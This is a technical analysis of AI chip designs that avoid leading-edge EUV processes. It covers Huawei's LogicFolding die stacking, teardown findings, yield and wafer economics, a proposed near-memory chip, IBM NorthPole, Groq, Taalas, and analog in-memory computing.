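Here *V* is the voltage and *C* is the wire's capacitance, which grows with its length. Resistance also grows with length, so the signal delay grows with the square of the length. Designers speed up long wires by inserting buffers, small amplifiers that use power. A shorter wire needs fewer buffers and delivers the signal sooner. The designer can then raise the clock speed, or keep the same speed and lower the voltage, which saves a lot of energy because *V* is squared.

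### Huawei's Tau law and LogicFolding

He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, presented the company's approach at a conference in Shanghai in May 2026. *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026) argues that the industry should judge progress by how long signals take, written as τ (tau), instead of by transistor size. Huawei calls this the Tau law, but it is closer to a design goal, since the expected rate of improvement differs between phones, cars and AI systems. *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (Hutcheson, 2026), a TechInsights commentary, found "little new here".

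LogicFolding is the more concrete of the two. A processor works in steps set by a clock, and circuits called registers hold the data between steps. The slowest path between two registers limits the clock speed, and wires cause much of the delay on that path. Huawei moves some of the path's circuits to a second die that faces the first, so the signal crosses directly between the dies instead of travelling sideways.

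The bonds have to be very closely spaced for this to work. If the pads are much further apart than the wires on the chip's top layer, signals must take detours to reach them. He Tingbo's rule of thumb is that the pad pitch should be less than three times the pitch of those wires, and ideally equal to it. Huawei's pads have a pitch of 1.5 micrometres and its top wires a pitch of 720 nm, a ratio of about two.

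Huawei claims the following for its first folded chip, compared with the Kirin 9030 Pro:

- Density rises from 155 to 238 million transistors per mm², or about 54% (Huawei rounds this to 55%).
- The main processor core runs at 3.1 GHz instead of 2.75 GHz.
- Wires in a representative core are about 30% shorter.
- The main core is 41% more power-efficient.

In He Tingbo's papers the chip is called the Kirin 2026. Huawei launched it in September 2026 as the Kirin 9050 Pro, the processor in a folding phone.

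### What independent teardowns found

The launch figures all came from Huawei, and nobody had checked them independently, as TechRadar's *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* pointed out. Since then, the Chinese review channel Geekerwan has had a laboratory slice the chip open, and the semiconductor analyst Kurnal has published photographs of both dies. Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* describes both. (Qualcomm disputes the headline and says the deal does not concern LogicFolding, according to Centrum.cz.)

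The teardowns confirm that the chip has two dies, bonded face to face with copper. ITHome's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* reports that each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm². At a 1.5-micrometre pitch, a die of that size has room for 54 million pads, which is consistent with Huawei's figure of about 50 million links. Only 10–15% of the links carry signals, and most of the others supply power.

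Huawei has folded less of the chip than "two layers of logic" suggests. In the main core, the upper die holds the arithmetic units and the lower die holds the core's caches. The graphics processor and the neural processing unit (NPU), which runs AI models, also have logic above memory. The lower die holds a shared cache as well as most of the connections to memory, cameras and the display. The design resembles AMD's stacked cache, except that the split runs through each core. He Tingbo says Huawei folded only selected critical paths. The photographs can't show how many of these paths cross between the dies. Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed the density figure.

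### Transistors per wafer

Huawei measures density per square millimetre of footprint, the area of the chip seen from above. That suits a phone, where space is tight, but a country short of wafers needs to count the silicon in both layers. The table counts both, using Huawei's densities. The transistor counts assume full density everywhere, so only their ratio is meaningful.

| | Kirin 9030 Pro, one die | Kirin 9050 Pro, two dies | Change |
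|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | about 140 mm² | 121 mm² | −14% |
| Silicon used | about 140 mm² | 241 mm² | +72% |
| Transistors per mm² of footprint | 155 million | 238 million | +54% |
| Transistors per mm² of silicon | 155 million | 119 million | −23% |
| Transistors per chip | 21.7 billion | 28.7 billion | +32% |

The folded chip has about a third more transistors but uses 72% more silicon, so each wafer provides 23% fewer transistors. Folding only a few paths doesn't reduce the extra silicon needed, because the second die covers the whole of the first.

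Huawei's density figures are also higher than the industry's usual formula would give. Huawei calculates density as 2 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height), where gate pitch is the spacing of transistor gates and cell height is the height of a standard circuit block. For SMIC's N+3 process, Ahmad and Wagner measured these as 57 nm and 228 nm, which gives 154 million transistors per square millimetre. The usual formula, a weighted average of the densities of two common circuits, gives 113 million. Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) quotes analyst Wu Zihao, who puts the inflation at 35.7% and the folded chip's true density at 175 million. The old and new figures are inflated by the same factor, so the 54% gain and the 23% loss are unaffected.

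The loss matters less if the two dies come from different processes. Geekerwan says the upper die uses a somewhat more advanced process, and ITHome cites one analyst who thinks the upper die is N+3 and the lower die is the older N+2. In that case, each N+3 wafer supports 54% more transistors than before, with an N+2 wafer supplying the lower dies. That would help a manufacturer with idle N+2 lines. But SMIC probably makes both processes with much of the same equipment, so an N+2 wafer may well displace an N+3 one.

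AI performance depends more on arithmetic than on transistor counts, so the NPU provides a rough test. Its silicon area, counting both dies, grew by 150%. Geekerwan measured 68 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with the 29 trillion that Huawei gives for the earlier chip. If both figures use the same number format, the new NPU does 2.3 times the work on 2.5 times the silicon, and a wafer of folded NPUs would do about 6% less arithmetic than a wafer of flat ones.

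### Why fold an AI chip

Stacking could still help large AI chips that have reached the limit on die size, because a second layer adds transistors without making the die larger.

Connections are the other limit. The computing power of a square die with sides of length *N* grows with *N*², but its edges, which carry the connections to memory and other chips, grow only with *N*. He Tingbo proposes moving memory, power supply and optical links from the edges to the faces of the die, so that they also grow with *N*². The geometric argument is sound, but it applies equally to 3 nm chips, and Huawei does not expect to use LogicFolding in an AI processor until the Ascend 990, around 2030.

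Huawei's longer-term target wouldn't necessarily save wafers either. The company aims for at least 400 million transistors per mm² by 2031, a density it compares to a 1.4 nm process. The usual formula puts that density at 295 million. Ahmad and Wagner think the target implies a third layer, some use of EUV or much more aggressive DUV patterning. With three layers, each would average 98 million transistors per mm², less than N+3 already achieves with one.

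### Heat

Two active layers produce heat in the footprint of one, and heat from one layer has to pass through the other to escape. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, September 2026 preprint) argues that most of a chip's energy is used to move data, so shorter paths can make a folded chip cooler.

TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) summarises measurements showing that, at the same performance as the previous chip, power fell by 66% in the NPU, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the main core. The NPU kept its output of 29 trillion operations a second at a 63% lower clock speed, and its voltage dropped from 0.85 to 0.55 V. Power per unit of area fell by 73%.

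Most of the NPU's saving comes from the lower voltage. Energy per operation varies with the square of the voltage, and (0.55 ÷ 0.85)² is 0.42, so the voltage alone accounts for a 58% cut. Everything else, including the shorter wires, has to save only about a fifth of the remaining energy to bring the total to 66%. This estimate ignores leakage, the current that transistors draw even when idle, but including it is unlikely to change the result much.

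The voltage could fall that far because the clock ran so slowly, and the NPU maintained its output with more arithmetic units. A flat chip with 2.5 times the silicon could do much the same. The NPU results are therefore mainly evidence that extra silicon saves power, and only weak evidence about folding.

The main core is a better test because it cannot maintain its speed simply by adding parallel units. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that the core's voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 V at equal performance, which accounts for 33 of the 41 percentage points. The shorter paths plausibly made this lower voltage possible.

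These tests are weak evidence about data-centre chips. A phone processor that draws 5 W over 121 mm² produces 0.04 W of heat per mm², while an H100 produces about 0.86 W, roughly 20 times as much. Two stacked layers with the H100's power density would produce 1.7 W per mm². AI operators also want their chips to run at full speed nearly all the time, whereas Huawei took its measurements with performance held at the old level. He Tingbo acknowledges that power use can rise if designers put all the time saved into higher clock speeds. Slower clocks would keep a folded AI chip cool but reduce the computing power from each wafer.

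### Yield and testing

Huawei bonds whole wafers and cuts them apart afterwards. The alternative is to cut up one wafer first, test the dies and place only the good ones on the other wafer. Professor B.W. Yang of National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, quoted by TechSoda, attributes Huawei's choice to export controls. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict the machines that place single dies, while the Austrian firm EVG still sells machines for whole wafers. The Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech also supply bonding equipment.

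Bonding whole wafers makes fine alignment easier, but a good die may end up bonded to a bad one. The yields of the two layers multiply:

stack yield = yield of upper die × yield of lower die × bonding yield

Epoch AI's estimate for SMIC's phone chips implies a defect density at which 73% of 121 mm² dies work, so both dies in a stack would work 53% of the time. The previous chip's single 140 mm² die would work 69% of the time. With its lower yield and fewer transistors per unit of silicon, the stacked chip would provide 41% fewer working transistors per wafer than the previous chip, even with perfect bonding.

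Huawei reports much better results. According to Caixin, He Tingbo says the bonding yield is nearly 100%, with spare connections to replace faulty ones, and the whole chip's yield is slightly better than its predecessor's. If that is right, the loss is close to 23%. Designers can repair much of a cache with spare rows, which would help a chip whose lower die is mostly cache. However, Huawei uses the 9050 Pro only in its most expensive phones, and ITHome reports a suspicion that packaging yield is still low.

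Stacking would reduce yield more for larger dies. If the Ascend 950's dies yield 35%, as estimated earlier, only 12% of bonded pairs would work. Spare cores would raise that figure, but each core spans both layers, so a fault in either layer disables the whole core.

Testing is also harder, because a fab cannot run a core whose halves are on separate wafers until it has joined them. The stack also needs vertical connections through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), to reach the package below. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 of them, which take up 8% of the lower die's usable area. Huawei gives a failure rate below 100 per million, or up to eight failures per chip, and says that spare vias fix 99.9% of these failures. At those rates, fewer than 1% of chips would have a fault that could not be repaired.

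Transistors on two different wafers also vary more than transistors on the same wafer, which disrupts the timing of signals that cross between them. Ordinary design software places circuits on a single plane, and He Tingbo says the most important investment for the next decade is software that can place them across several layers. Researchers at Peking University have built a prototype of such software, which cut wire length by 30% in their own tests.

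### TSMC's head start

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the Tau law soon after the May announcement. *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*, Nenni's post on SemiWiki, cites a press report in which Huang called stacking a very good technology that could double, triple or quadruple transistor counts without a finer process. But he said it was no threat to TSMC, which had been developing die stacking and hybrid bonding for nearly a decade.

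Huang's company depends on TSMC for its chips, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the evidence supports him. TSMC announced its stacking technology, SoIC, in 2018 and put it into mass production in 2022. Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's counting method to AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, and got 460 million transistors per mm² in 2026, well above the 295 million Huawei hopes to reach in 2031.

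TSMC's bond pitch is coarser, at 6 micrometres in 2025 and 4.5 by 2029 according to its roadmap. By He Tingbo's rule, that is too coarse to split a core efficiently, though it is fine enough to stack caches under logic. Huawei may therefore lead in bond pitch, if independent measurements confirm its figure. But TSMC's customers can stack dies with better transistors, just as they can put 3 nm dies in large packages, so stacking is unlikely to close the gap between old and new nodes.

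### Wei Shaojun's near-memory proposal

Wei's proposal uses the same bonding to join logic to memory. In a speech on 25 November 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, he said that Chinese 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips, which are made on a process in TSMC's 5 nm family. This is a form of near-memory computing, which places processors close to memory to reduce data movement. The arithmetic is still done in ordinary digital circuits. Wei also wants the chip to be "software-defined", so that programs can reconfigure it for different tasks.

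The public specification is short:

- 120 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second) and 2 TFLOPS per watt, which together imply about 60 W;
- 85% less energy than "traditional architectures" for a computing centre of 10²¹ operations a second;
- 57% of the cost of conventional systems.

Wei did not give a number format, die area, memory capacity or bandwidth, or say which system he used as the baseline for energy and cost. At the time, Tom's Hardware found no evidence that the chip existed or that Chinese companies could build it. The Kirin 9050 Pro has since weakened the doubt about manufacturing, because it shows that Huawei and its suppliers can bond wafers in volume. But bonding DRAM to logic is a different task, and no working example of Wei's design has appeared.

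The claim is two TFLOPS per watt, or 0.5 picojoules per operation, but how impressive that is depends on the number format, which is not given. The table compares the claim with Nvidia's B200, a two-die Blackwell chip that draws 1,200 W, and with an H100 circuit moved to 14 nm, where it would use about three times the power.

| If Wei's figure is in | Wei's claim | B200 | H100 circuit on 14 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
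| FP16 | 0.5 pJ | 0.48 pJ | 2.1 pJ |
| FP8 | 0.5 pJ | 0.24 pJ | 1.05 pJ |
| FP4 | 0.5 pJ | 0.12 pJ | – |

In FP16, the chip would match Blackwell's efficiency, which fits Wei's comparison with Nvidia's 4 nm products. But it would have to use a quarter of the energy of an H100 circuit on the same process. If moving data takes 80% of a chip's energy, as He Tingbo estimates, the design would have to eliminate about 95% of that movement energy, which seems very unlikely for a general-purpose chip. In FP8, it would need to eliminate about two thirds, which is much more plausible, but Blackwell would be twice as efficient as the chip.

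The chip's speed is modest in any number format. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* cites Chinese press reports that Wei said his figures surpass those of Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 TFLOPS in FP16 at up to 400 W. Wei's chip could be more efficient than the A100, but it is slower. Matching one B200 in FP16 would take about 21 of Wei's chips, and a data centre performing 10²¹ operations a second would need 8.3 million of them, drawing 500 MW.

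The 85% energy saving also depends on comparison with an inefficient conventional centre. If 500 MW is 15% of what that centre draws, it draws 3,300 MW and uses 3.3 picojoules per operation. An H100 installation uses about half as much energy per operation, including cooling and networking.

### What short memory paths speed up

A language model writing an answer reads its weights from memory for every token. With 8-bit weights, each byte read supports two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip serves a batch of *b* users at once, it can use each weight *b* times before reading the next:

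operations a second that memory can supply = 2 × *b* × bandwidth in bytes a second

Wei's chip would need 60 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth to keep 120 TFLOPS busy for a single user. At the 2.5 terabytes a second of AMD's stacked cache, the arithmetic units would be busy only 4% of the time, and keeping them fully busy would take a batch of 24 users. A larger die could have more connections than AMD's, but the DRAM also has to read the data fast enough.

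Near-memory designs therefore help most when a chip generates answers for a few users who want quick replies. They help much less with processing prompts or training, where the chip applies each weight to many tokens at a time. Old transistors also limit the gain. If memory bandwidth accounts for 26% of the running time on 12 nm hardware, as *Defying Moore* estimated, infinitely fast memory would make such a chip only 1.35 times as fast.

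Memory capacity is also a problem. A 14 nm chip would need about 370 mm² of logic to reach 120 TFLOPS in FP16, assuming the H100's transistor count per operation and the density Cerebras reached on 16 nm. A DRAM die of that size would hold at most about 15 gigabytes, based on the density Ahmad and Wagner give for a newer process at the Chinese memory maker CXMT. DeepSeek-R1 would then need some 45 chips just to hold its weights at one byte each, and the chips would have to exchange data over much slower links. Stacking several layers of DRAM would help, but each extra layer adds bonding losses and traps heat. DRAM cells lose their charge faster when hot and need refreshing more often, so the low power of Wei's chip, about 0.16 W per mm² on this estimate, is an advantage.

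At that size, a wafer would hold about 155 logic dies and provide 19 PFLOP/s in FP16 before yield losses, a quarter of what a wafer of Blackwell dies provides. Each logic wafer would also need at least one DRAM wafer. But the design would use no HBM or silicon interposer, and fabs can make both 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM without EUV. The main new equipment would be the bonding machines. If someone built it and the energy figures held up in FP8, it could add compute for serving models while HBM, packaging and EUV machines are all in short supply.

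## Specialised digital chips on 12 nm and 14 nm: IBM NorthPole and Groq

Wei's chip exists only as a specification, but two American companies have built processors that put memory even closer to the arithmetic units, on nodes that don't need EUV. IBM's NorthPole is a 12 nm research chip, and the start-up Groq made a 14 nm commercial chip. Both keep a model's weights in SRAM on the processor die and have no external memory. They are a good test of whether better design can outweigh the disadvantages of an older process.

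### The energy cost of fetching a weight

Reading one bit from HBM takes roughly 4 picojoules, so fetching an 8-bit weight takes about 32. An H100 then uses at most 0.7 picojoules for the two operations it does with that weight. For a single user, fetching the weight takes about 45 times as much energy as using it.

As with Wei's chip, serving users in batches spreads the cost of each fetch, and at a batch of 45 the two costs are about equal. But larger batches slow down every reply and don't help with data that belongs to one user, such as the KV cache. This cache holds thousands of numbers for each token in a conversation, and the language model rereads them whenever it writes a later token.

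Reading a bit from a small block of SRAM a fraction of a millimetre away takes very roughly 0.1 picojoules. But SRAM uses six transistors per bit, so a large die on these older nodes holds a few hundred megabytes, while the HBM beside an H100 holds 80 gigabytes.

### NorthPole's layout and first results

IBM's NorthPole has 256 identical cores in a 16 by 16 grid. Each core has its own arithmetic units and 0.75 megabytes of SRAM, and 4,096 wires cross it in each direction to carry data to other cores. Another 32 megabytes of SRAM hold data entering or leaving the chip. The chip has 22 billion transistors on about 800 mm². It computes mostly with 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit integers, and its software fixes the order of operations in advance, so no core waits for a slow memory read.

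NorthPole's cores can read their SRAM at a combined 13 terabytes a second. Supplying data that fast from HBM would take about 400 W, roughly ten times what a NorthPole card draws.

Modha, Akopyan and colleagues (2023), in *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, tested NorthPole on ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying images. The chip processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made on a comparable 12 nm process, and its delay was 22 times shorter. The Next Platform identifies the GPU as Nvidia's V100, which has nearly the same die size and number of transistors as NorthPole. NorthPole also processed five times as many images per joule as the H100, reaching 571 according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), a review of brain-inspired chips.

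NorthPole and the V100 are made on roughly the same process, so the factor of 25 between them comes from design. By the earlier power figures, moving a circuit from 12 nm to 5 nm cuts its power by a factor of only 2.3. On this task, the gain from design was about ten times the gain from three years of process development. NorthPole's lead over the H100 is smaller because Nvidia had improved its designs by then.

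However, ResNet-50 is an easy case. Its weights, about 25 million at 8 bits each, fill roughly an eighth of the SRAM in NorthPole's cores. Large language models have thousands of times as many weights.

### NorthPole on a language model

IBM then ran a language model with 3 billion parameters on 16 cards in one server (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024, *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*). Each of the model's 14 layers had its own card, and the output stage used the other two. The cards generated 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user, and drew 672 W in total.

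Links between the cards hardly mattered because each card passes on only a few thousand numbers per token after finishing its layer. That adds up to a few tenths of a gigabyte a second, and the cards' ordinary server slots can carry about 8 gigabytes a second. This partly answers the objection about slow links, although models that exchange data among many experts for each token need more bandwidth.

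The table shows NorthPole's tokens per joule as a multiple of each GPU's on the same model. In the "many users" column, each GPU served 64 users at once, except the H100, which served 16.

| GPU | Node | GPU power assumed | Ratio, many users | Ratio, one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 5 nm | 72 W | 2.2 | 28 |
| L40S | 5 nm | 350 W | 4.9 | 61 |
| A100 | 7 nm | 400 W | 5.3 | 60 |
| H100 | 4 nm (5 nm family) | 700 W | 8.8 | 73 |

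IBM's headline figure of 72.7 comes from the last column, which overstates the gap. Appuswamy and colleagues could not measure GPU power at each batch size, so they assumed full power throughout, but a GPU serving one user probably draws much less. The "many users" column is more reliable, though an H100 would probably do better with more than 16 users.

NorthPole also used 4-bit numbers throughout, while the GPUs combined 4-bit weights with 16-bit intermediate results because no software existed for pure 4-bit arithmetic. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute most of NorthPole's advantage to memory bandwidth and less to precision.

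The fairest comparison is with the L4, a low-power chip built for running models. NorthPole outperformed it by a factor of 2.2, even though the L4's newer process alone gave it an advantage of about 2.3 times. This suggests that NorthPole's design, including its simpler arithmetic, gave it about a fivefold advantage. IBM ran these tests itself, on conversations of only 2,048 tokens.

The advantage looks smaller on larger models. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 of the same 12 nm cards. A model with 8 billion parameters used 84 cards, and one with 120 billion used 440. The 84 cards and their servers drew 10 kW and generated about 9,600 tokens a second, or just under one token per joule. The 3-billion-parameter model ran at 42 tokens per joule counting only the cards' power, which would be roughly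 17 with the servers included.

A model 2.7 times as large therefore took about 17 times as much energy per token. One reason is that IBM doubled the precision of the intermediate results to 8 bits. Another is probably idle time. IBM split the 8-billion-parameter model into about 80 stages, each on its own card, and each stage processes one user's token at a time. With only 28 users, about two thirds of the cards should be idle at any moment. IBM could not add users because each one's KV cache also has to fit in SRAM. Doubling the conversation length to 4,096 tokens halved the number of users to 14.

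### Groq's first chip

Groq designed its chip to generate text as fast as possible for each user. GlobalFoundries makes the die, which is about 725 mm², on 14 nm, and a compiler schedules every operation in advance (Patel and Nishball, 2024, *Groq Inference Tokenomics*). The chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM, which it reads at up to 80 terabytes a second, and delivers 188 TFLOPS in FP16 at a rated 215 W (Groq, 2024). That is 1.1 picojoules per operation. An H100 uses 0.7, but its circuit would use about 2.1 on 14 nm, roughly twice as much as Groq's chip.

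In November 2023 Groq (2023) reported more than 300 tokens a second per user on Llama-2 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. TinyML's *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* cites a Groq engineer as saying the demonstration ran on 576 chips. With 8-bit weights, the model takes 70 gigabytes, which fills the memory of about 300 chips, leaving the rest of the memory for KV caches and other data.

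Groq also used 576 chips to run Mixtral, another open model, which fits on one or two H100s. At Groq's average of 185 W per chip, the 576 chips draw 107 kW. The system also included 144 ordinary processors, according to Patel and Nishball.

Silicon was a smaller problem. A 300 mm wafer fits about 73 Groq dies, so 576 chips take eight wafers, which cost less than $6,000 each. Groq's silicon cost about four times as much as the dies (about $2,000) and HBM (about $9,200) in a server with eight H100s, but Groq avoided HBM and advanced packaging.

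Patel and Nishball found that Groq's systems needed less spending on silicon per token than Nvidia's when each user wanted the fastest possible reply. But Nvidia's systems did about ten times as much work per dollar of components when users could wait and the operator wanted the most tokens from the hardware.

### Holding a trillion parameters

Large models make the shortage of SRAM much worse. The number of chips needed to hold one copy is:

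chips = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 ÷ memory per chip in bytes

A trillion parameters at 4 bits take 500 gigabytes. The table counts only the weights and assumes that every die works.

| | Memory per chip | Chips | Logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole (12 nm) | 192 MB SRAM | 2,604 | 40 |
| Groq's first chip (14 nm) | 230 MB SRAM | 2,174 | 30 |
| H100 (5 nm) | 80 GB HBM | 7 | 0.1 |
| Rubin (3 nm) | 288 GB HBM | 2 | less than 0.1 |

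The HBM chips also use DRAM wafers, about half of one for 500 gigabytes. Including that, the SRAM chips still need about 50 times as much silicon. In practice the gap would be wider. At IBM's ratio of 440 cards for 120 billion parameters, a trillion parameters would take about 3,700 cards, or 56 wafers. Faulty dies would raise the wafer count further, and Patel and Nishball think Groq's design is less suited than Nvidia's to selling dies with the faulty parts switched off.

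A fab that makes 30,000 wafers a month could still produce the chips for 1,000 copies. But each copy would need more than 2,000 dies, which would draw about 470 kW and require boards, servers and links.

### When many users share the copy

Thirty wafers would be far too much silicon for one user, but any number of users can share the same weights. Each user does, however, need a separate KV cache, which takes about 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits in a design like DeepSeek-R1's. That comes to 70 megabytes for a 2,000-token conversation and 3.5 gigabytes for a 100,000-token coding session.

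| Users | Groq wafers, 2,000 tokens each | Groq wafers, 100,000 tokens each | H100s, 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| 100 | 30 | 51 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 34 | 238 | 50 |

The silicon needed per user falls almost a thousandfold as the number of users grows from one to 1,000 if conversations are short, but levels off at about a fifth of a wafer if they are long, because each new user adds 15 chips' worth of cache.

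The cache also limits how much of their arithmetic capacity the chips can use. Suppose the model uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which takes about 64 billion operations. At 300 tokens a second, each user needs 19 TFLOPS, so a Groq chip has enough arithmetic capacity for ten users. But its SRAM would hold the caches of only three users with short conversations, even if the chip stored no weights, so at least two thirds of its arithmetic units would be idle. With 100,000-token conversations, the chip would use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity.

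If the cache were not a limit, Groq's SRAM design would need four to five times as many logic wafers as the H100, instead of about 270 times as many. A wafer of Groq's 14 nm dies performs 14 PFLOP/s in FP16, and a wafer of H100 dies performs 62. SRAM chips come closest to this smaller gap with small models, short conversations and users who will pay for speed. Stacked DRAM would raise the limit by giving each chip far more memory.

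### Taalas: one model fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Canadian start-up, removes the need to store weights in SRAM by building them into the circuit. Its first chip, the HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Taalas says the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 mm² and generates more than 17,000 tokens a second for one user. On the same model, Cerebras generates about 2,000 and Groq about 600, according to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

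The HC1 has about 6.6 transistors per parameter, counting every transistor on the chip, while storing a 4-bit weight in SRAM takes 24, not counting the arithmetic circuits. At the HC1's density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips, or two wafers, instead of 30 or 40 wafers. Users' KV caches would still need SRAM or some other memory.

But heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* identifies the HC1's process as TSMC's N6, which uses EUV for some layers. TSMC's original 7 nm process uses only DUV, and designers can move circuits between the two fairly easily. The older process is less dense, so the same chip would probably exceed the maximum die size, and Taalas would have to split the model over two dies.

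The bigger weakness is that nobody can change the model after manufacture. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas announced the chip in February 2026. Taalas also compressed the weights to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*), which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A fixed chip makes sense only if people will still want to run its model years later. That is unlikely while models improve every few months, but it could become likely if AI systems become good enough for a large amount of routine work.

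### Where the successors went

Groq planned to move to 4 nm as early as 2024. In December 2025, Nvidia signed a $20 billion deal for Groq's technology and staff. *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the first resulting chip, Groq 3, uses Samsung's 4 nm process. Two more generations are planned. Cerebras also moved from 16 nm to 7 nm and then 5 nm. NorthPole was still on 12 nm in late 2025, but IBM has kept it as a research prototype.

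Nvidia said in August 2026 that Groq 3 was in full production. The chip has 500 megabytes of SRAM, so storing a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 1,000 of them, or four racks of 256. Nvidia describes an arrangement in which Rubin GPUs hold the KV caches in HBM and do the work that reads them, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward layers, whose weights are the same for every user. A Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for a copy of the model and the caches of about 5,800 users with 100,000-token conversations. AMD plans a similar pairing with Cerebras's processors, according to Avcıoğlu (2026), in *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase*.

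Groq 3 generated 3,400 tokens a second running Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that Nvidia ran this test on a private service, whereas competitors' figures come from live public services. Nvidia also claims that adding Groq chips to Rubin gives up to 35 times the output per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. Tom's Hardware reports that this comparison is with Blackwell, so part of the gain comes from Rubin itself.

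Groq 3 eases the shortages of HBM and TSMC 3 nm capacity, since it needs no HBM of its own and is made on Samsung's 4 nm process. But that process relies on EUV, and its capacity is already tight. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, puts the chip's use at about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027.

The designers' choices show that specialised chips also benefit from newer nodes and that companies move to them when they can, but not that the older versions are useless in a shortage. From 14 nm to 4 nm, Groq's memory per chip rose 2.2-fold, its bandwidth 1.9-fold and its 8-bit arithmetic 1.6-fold, although peak transistor density rises about sixfold between 16 nm and 5 nm. A smaller die might explain part of the difference, and SRAM has also almost stopped shrinking. A manufacturer without EUV could therefore make the Groq half of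 Nvidia's system on 14 nm with a little over twice as many chips, but would still need HBM for the other half.

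## Analog computing inside memory

NorthPole and Groq's chips place memory closer to the arithmetic circuits, but they still read every weight before using it. Analog in-memory computing removes that step because the cells that store the weights also do the multiplying, using electric currents instead of binary numbers. The circuits do not need small transistors, and most of the chips described below use 14 nm to 40 nm processes.

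### Multiplying with currents

Each memory cell is a resistor with an adjustable conductance (how easily current flows through it), which represents a weight. The cells sit in a grid, where horizontal wires carry the inputs as voltages and vertical wires collect the currents. The table shows a grid of four cells, with conductance in microsiemens (µS).

| | Column A | Column B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, input 0.2 V | 10 µS | 20 µS |
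| Row 2, input 0.1 V | 30 µS | 5 µS |
| Current at the bottom | 5.0 µA | 4.5 µA |

By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage across it. In column A, the cells pass 10 × 0.2 = 2 µA and 30 × 0.1 = 3 µA. Currents that meet in a wire add up, so the column carries 5 µA. The grid produces both column currents in one step, and together they are the product of the weight matrix and the input vector.

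A grid of 512 by 512 cells does 262,144 multiplications in one step. Weights can be negative but conductance can't, so designers store each weight as the difference between two cells' conductances and subtract one current from the other. Most of the computation in running a neural network is matrix multiplication of this kind.

### Errors and converters

Analog circuits make small errors that digital ones avoid. If the 30 µS cell ends up at 33 µS, column A carries 5.3 µA and the answer is 6% too high. Conductance also drifts after programming, reading adds random noise, and the voltage sags along long wires. Random errors partly cancel in a long column, because the signal grows with the number of cells while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. Drift in one direction does not cancel, so operators have to recalibrate the chip.

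The rest of the computer needs digital numbers, so an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures each column's output, which adds a rounding error. An ADC with steps of 1 µA would report column B's 4.5 µA as 4 or 5 µA.

One ADC conversion reads a whole column, so with 512 rows its energy is spread over 512 multiplications. Longer columns spread the energy further but make the signal harder to measure. When a column adds *h* products with random signs, the typical total grows with √*h*, but the ADC has to handle the largest possible total, which grows with *h*. A typical signal therefore fills about 1/√*h* of the range, or 1/23 with 512 rows. A 9-bit ADC distinguishes 512 levels, but most results would fall within about 23 of them.

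Using more bits recovers the lost detail, but at high resolution each extra bit roughly quadruples the energy of a conversion, because halving the thermal noise takes four times the capacitance.

In *SMART-AIMC*, Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026) simulated this trade-off on Llama 2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Chen and Verma work at both Princeton and EnCharge AI, a start-up that develops analog AI chips. The paper's design adds up charge on metal capacitors, which fabs can make very precisely, instead of currents through resistors. This removes most of the analog noise and leaves the ADC as the main source of error and the largest user of energy in the array.

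The errors increased the model's perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The digital version scored 5.5. The analog version, with a mix of 9-bit and 12-bit ADCs, scored 5.7 with 128 rows, 7.0 with 512, 12 with 1,024 and 344 with 2,048, where the model was useless.

At 512 rows, with 12-bit ADCs for 80% of the work, the model averaged 65.8% on seven reasoning tests, against 66.6% for the digital version, and used a seventh as much energy on multiplications by fixed weights. Using fewer 12-bit ADCs raised the energy saving to 9.4-fold but cut the score to 59.9%. These scores assume no analog noise. Adding random noise equal to 0.4 of the ADC's smallest step cut the 59.9% score to 38.4%, so a real chip would need very low-noise circuits to match the simulation.

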